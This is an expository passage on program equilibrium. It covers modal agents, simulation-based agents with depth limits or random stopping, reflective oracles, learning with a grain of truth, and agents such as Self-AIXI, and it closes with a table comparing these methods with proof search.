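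PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, which raises the question of whether some modal agent does best against all others. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to ranking modal agents this way.

Some opponents reward bad behavior. TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent does at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents.

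It is also unclear which weaknesses should count. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and modal agents can't tell them apart. JustBot therefore looks as safe as FairBot if we consider only its results against modal agents.

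Barasz and colleagues answer that one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, because most opponents will either ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or respond to them sensibly, like FairBot. PrudentBot does well against both kinds. The researchers admit they don't know how to turn this into a precise standard.

The answer works less well for the third obstacle, a family of programs called WaitFairBot. These programs follow FairBot's rule with a delay. They defect at every height up to some number K, so up to that height they behave exactly like DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on doing so at some height, and if K is larger than that, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at height K. From height K + 1 on, WaitFairBot cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at all lower heights from K upward, so it keeps defecting.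 Both programs would cooperate with a cooperator, but they defect against each other because WaitFairBot's delay is too long. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, including PrudentBot, fails in this way when K is large enough.

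## Simulation that stops and oracles that answer with probabilities

Proof search avoids the regress because no program has to run another, but it works only if the agent can find a suitable proof. Simulation needs no proof, since an agent can run a program without understanding it. The regress followed from three premises about simulation: simulating a step takes at least one step, each program runs the other to the end, and neither answers before that run has ended. Programs that simulate each other can still finish if they sometimes answer without starting another run. With a reflective oracle, the first premise no longer holds, because the oracle answers in one step however long the program would run.

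### Counting down to zero

The simplest way to stop nested simulation is with a counter that falls by one with each nested run. When it reaches zero, the program returns a fixed move without simulating anything. The programmer's choice of this move can decide the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent takes one box whenever its simulation of U() pays 1,000,000, and both boxes otherwise. The agent then makes the same choice at every count as it does at zero.

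In other games the size of the limit matters too. In the game of chicken, a driver should swerve if the other goes straight, and go straight if the other swerves:

```
def A(opponent, n):
    if n == 0:
        return "straight"
    if opponent(A, n - 1) == "straight":
        return "swerve"
    return "straight"
```

The program goes straight if its count starts at 0, swerves at 1, goes straight at 2, and so on. Two copies therefore crash if both start at even numbers, and both swerve if both start at odd numbers, although either could safely have gone straight. In each case both predictions are wrong because each copy predicts what the other would do at a count one lower than its real one. Raising the limit doesn't help, since the answer keeps alternating. If one copy starts at 10 and the other at 9, both predictions are correct, but the game provides no basis for deciding which driver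 should have the higher number.

An opponent that knows the limit can also exploit it. Suppose a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates at zero and otherwise copies the move it sees in its simulation. Two copies that start at 10 cooperate, but each simulates the other with a count of 9, so neither simulates what the other does at 10. An opponent can cooperate at every count below 10 and defect at 10, which earns it 3 and leaves the copying program with 0. If both programmers use this strategy, both programs defect. Similarly, players in a repeated game have no reason to cooperate in a round they know is the last.

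### Stopping at random

Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, from 2019, has no count that an opponent could recognize. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
def A(opponent):
    if random() < EPSILON:
        return "C"
    return opponent(A)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. Let N be the expected number of runs, including the first. Then N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about one chain in 170 is longer than 100. The chain ends with probability 1. Its last run returns C and every earlier run copies that result, so the two programs always cooperate.

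A program that always defects gets 3 when the FairBot cooperates immediately and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 0.05. This is slightly more than the 1 from mutual defection, but much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability c has an expected payoff of 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c. This rises with c when ε is below one half, so two ε-grounded FairBots are then a program equilibrium. A smaller ε reduces a defector's payoff but makes the chains longer.

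This argument assumes that the opponent can't tell whether it is in a simulation or in the real game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares the nested runs to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The innermost run is the first round, and each outer run responds to the run directly inside it. In this game too, the players don't know whether the current round is the last. A more general version of the program replaces copying with any rule π that chooses a move based on the opponent's previous one.

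### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and these start (2 − 2ε)² more. The expected total is infinite if ε is one half or less, and the program may never halt if ε is below one half. A run halts if it starts no others or if both of the runs it starts halt, so the probability h that it halts satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². When ε is below one half, h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), so with ε = 0.05 the program halts only about 5 percent of the time.

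Simulating one randomly chosen opponent limits the number of runs, and in some games this is enough. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 for herself. If each program copies a randomly chosen opponent, nobody gains by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3.

The method fails when the players need to know who defected first. In another game, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone or keep 8. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected first, or may only be punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

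Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program choose its round before it simulates anything. All programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so the program acts as if three rounds had already taken place. To find out what happened in them, it runs every program, including itself, on three shorter versions of the list, with the first one, two or three numbers removed. The shortest version begins with 0.02, so a program that receives it moves immediately. Each simulated program is in an earlier round than the program that simulates it, so the nesting must end.

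Many of these runs are duplicates. In the three-player example, a single program sets off 63 simulated runs, counting the nested ones, but only 9 are distinct. Without stored results, the programs halt with probability 1, but their expected running time is still infinite for small ε. If they store and reuse results, it is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε. Storing results couldn't help with the original regress because no run ever finished.

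### Which agreements simulation can support

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs that some combination of independent strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Economists call such results folk theorems. Tennenholtz's programs compare source code, as CliqueBot does. Cooper and colleagues asked how much of the theorem still holds if programs can only run each other.

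Almost all of it does if the programs share a list of random numbers. They can then support any such payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. If each program has its own random numbers, the result holds when every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the game with transfers. A player who defects in that game gains 5, but loses 3 when player 1 punishes them and another 3 when the remaining player stops cooperating. The others miss the defection with probability ε, so cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

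An example with three pirates shows what can go wrong without shared random numbers. They have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14. If at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each program's simulations. Each of the other pirates then sees the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 still expects 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If they punish him by defecting instead, he expects about 10.66.

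Cooper and colleagues consider a broad class of programs that learn about each other only through simulation. They prove that no programs in this class can make all three pirates cooperate if the programs' random numbers are independent. No one yet knows exactly which outcomes such programs can support.

Simulating an opponent more than once can sometimes help. In one game, player 1 has 3 dollars and may send them to player 2, and sending them doubles the amount to 6. Player 2 can keep all 6 or return 4. Suppose player 2's program keeps all 6 with probability g and otherwise returns 4, and player 1 sends the money only if the program returns 4 in a single simulation. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which reaches 2.25 when g is 1/4, while a program that always returns 4 gets 2. If player 1 requires the program to return 4 in two simulations, the expected payoff is (1 − g)²(2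 + 4g), and no positive g gives more than 2. The two simulations halt because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

Another approach gives the players a shared simulation device. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the players watch a simulated round of their own game before they move. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players also watch a simulation first, and so on. Everyone sees the same history. According to Cooper and colleagues, this setup also gives a full folk theorem, and their own programs with shared random numbers are roughly a decentralized version of the device.

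### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

Two players who both use a halting oracle still can't in general predict each other, because the oracle only answers questions about programs that don't consult it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano designed a different kind of oracle for this case in *Reflective Oracles*.

A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p. It asks whether the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. If M always returns 0 or 1 eventually, the rules are:

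- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

The obvious test is a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
def M():
    return 0 if oracle(M, 0.5) == "yes" else 1
```

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were more than one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make 1 − x equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make 1 − x equal to 1, also a contradiction. So x must be 0.5. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and under the third rule the oracle may answer at random.

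No prediction about the device with the two lights could be correct, because the device could reverse it. M can reverse each answer too, but the oracle describes M's probability, not its next output. M can narrow down this probability as closely as it likes by asking about other values of p. The answer is yes for p = 0.4 and no for p = 0.6, but M cannot learn from any of these answers what it will return this time.

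Separate calls to the oracle must be independent, even when the question is the same. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player might choose heads or tails based on the oracle's answer to a question. If the opponent could ask the same question and be sure of getting the same answer, it could predict the choice and win every time.

### Why such an oracle exists

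The existence proof starts with a table of guesses. For every program, the table has a guess at the probability that it returns 1, and for every question, a guess at the probability that the oracle answers yes. The proof then says which tables count as corrections of a given table:

1. If the guess for M is greater than p, the corrected probability of yes to the question (M, p) is 1. If it is less than p, the corrected probability is 0. If they are equal, any probability is acceptable.
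2. The corrected guess for a program depends only on its next step. A program about to halt gets 1 if its output is 1 and 0 if its output is 0. A program about to take an ordinary step gets the old guess for the state it will be in afterwards. If the program is about to call the oracle, its corrected guess is the average of the guesses for the two possible next states, weighted by the probability of each answer.

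A table that is one of its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. The proof that such a table exists uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the kind of theorem that also proves the existence of Nash equilibria. The theorem requires that any mixture of two corrections of a table is also a correction of it. The oracle therefore needs random answers, because if it could only answer yes or no when M's probability equals p, a mixture of those two answers would not be a correction.

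The theorem shows that an oracle exists, but not how to find one. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions about programs, provided those programs call the oracle a limited number of times and ask only questions from that set. Any method for finding an equilibrium of that game therefore finds the answers.

Reflective oracles avoid contradiction, but their definition may allow several consistent outcomes without selecting one. For example, a program might ask whether it returns 1 with a probability greater than one half, and return 1 if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, because the program then returns 1. Oracles that always answer no or answer yes half the time are also consistent. By contrast, the corresponding equation in provability logic, p ↔ □p, has only one solution,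 up to provable equivalence.

### From the oracle to equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Let u1 and u0 be the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (1 + u1 − u0)/2, asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. Suppose action 1 is taking 10 dollars, with a payoff of 1, and action 0 is taking 5 dollars, with a payoff of 0.5. The probability is then 0.75, so the agent takes the 10 dollars.

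To get the right probability, the program runs the world once with each action and flips a suitably weighted coin. The world may contain other agents of the same type, but each calls the oracle only once, so these runs end.

When several of these agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads with probability one half, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Fallenstein and colleagues present this as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world and need not be listed separately.

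The agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Even two identical copies defect, although the oracle lets each predict the other correctly. They follow causal decision theory, so each compares its own moves while holding the copy's move fixed. An agent with correct predictions still needs a decision theory to use them well.

### Players who have to learn about each other

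So far, the players know each other's programs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a range of hypotheses about each other's strategies and learn from repeated play. In 1993 they showed that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the class possible.

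The class of all computable strategies isn't enough, because a best response to uncertainty over that class may not be computable. Giving every program a stronger ordinary oracle doesn't help. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that, in the related problem of prediction, no program in the larger class can compute the best predictor for that class, however strong the ordinary oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts.

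Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used this fact in 2016 to solve the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues including Leike and Taylor, reports that the earlier work did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version quite correctly. The 2025 paper supplies a solution, using a class of strategies that all use the same reflective oracle. The class includes every computable strategy, as well as a mixed strategy that gives every member of the class some weight, which a player can use as a model of an unknown opponent.

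If the players know the game and it repeats forever, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, purely rational players may never learn enough, because trying unfamiliar actions can look too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1.

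John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet several reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives at least some minimum probability. The class with the reflective oracle violates this condition because it contains a strategy that in round t asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each acts differently from this strategy in at least one round.

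### How close a computer can get

The original existence proof left open how far reflective oracles are from being computable. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce estimates of each answer that converge to the correct value. The program doesn't show how close the current estimate is, so an agent that must decide now can't tell whether to rely on it. A halting oracle could compute this reflective oracle's probabilities to any desired accuracy, so reflective oracles need not be harder to obtain than the oracle in Slepnev's agent.

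All players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. Different reflective oracles can lead players to different equilibria, so sharing one settles part of what the players would otherwise have to coordinate. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for people who share a culture. It is less problematic for an agent that uses the oracle to predict itself.

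One such agent is Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. Self-AIXI predicts its own future behavior and chooses the best next action given that prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered possible, but they gave no class of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that strategies that use a reflective oracle form such a class.

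Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and remove the division between agent and environment. Their agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* have the same kind of oracle but defect in this situation because they follow causal decision theory.

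Meulemans and colleagues also introduce a second oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about one fixed predictor, which averages over all programs of a certain kind that use the oracle, giving more weight to simpler ones. If a program might run forever, a reflective oracle has to assign the missing probability to some output, possibly arbitrarily. The new oracle leaves that probability out. However, it requires all agents to have the same prior beliefs, and they can make only a limited number of oracle calls for each action, which rules out optimal planning over an unlimited future.

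Agents like Self-AIXI are also not certain to end up choosing well. The convergence argument depends on a condition about how well the agent does after an action it didn't expect to take. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for their broadest class of hypotheses. They instead prove that agents that plan further and further ahead converge to behavior that is nearly optimal according to their own beliefs.

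Kusum's results concern prediction alone. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the others follow no computable pattern. The usual form of Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal method of prediction, can fail to learn this rule, although a normalized version succeeds. The predictor with a reflective oracle also learns it. Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the rule where it applies and the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis refers to the predictor but still belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class.

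### Compared with proof search

| Method | Does it halt? | Can a computer run it? | Is the answer unique? | What must the other program be like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | Yes, if the other program also counts down | Yes | It depends on the limit and the move at zero | It must run and halt |
| Random stopping | With probability 1 against a copy | Yes | It depends on the move at the innermost run | It must run and halt |
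| Reflective oracle | Yes, given the oracle | Only through estimates that converge | No, different oracles can disagree | The agent needs its code, but doesn't have to understand it |
| Unlimited proof search | Yes, given a halting oracle | No | Yes, for fully modalized agents | PA must be able to prove what it does |
| Proof search with a length limit | Always | In principle, but very slowly | It can depend on the limit and the proof system | A short proof of what it does must exist |

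Simulation's main practical advantage is that it works even when the other program's code is hard to understand. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network's output, but anyone who has the network can run it. Simulation also detects defection easily. Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot needs at most one short run, while DupocBot has to check every possible proof up to its limit.

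However, the simulating program's running time depends on its opponent's. If the opponent runs forever, the simulation may too, whereas a proof search with a length limit always ends. The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, which FairBot never does. Programmers can make this loss as small as they like by lowering ε, but if ε is zero, two copies playing each other never finish.
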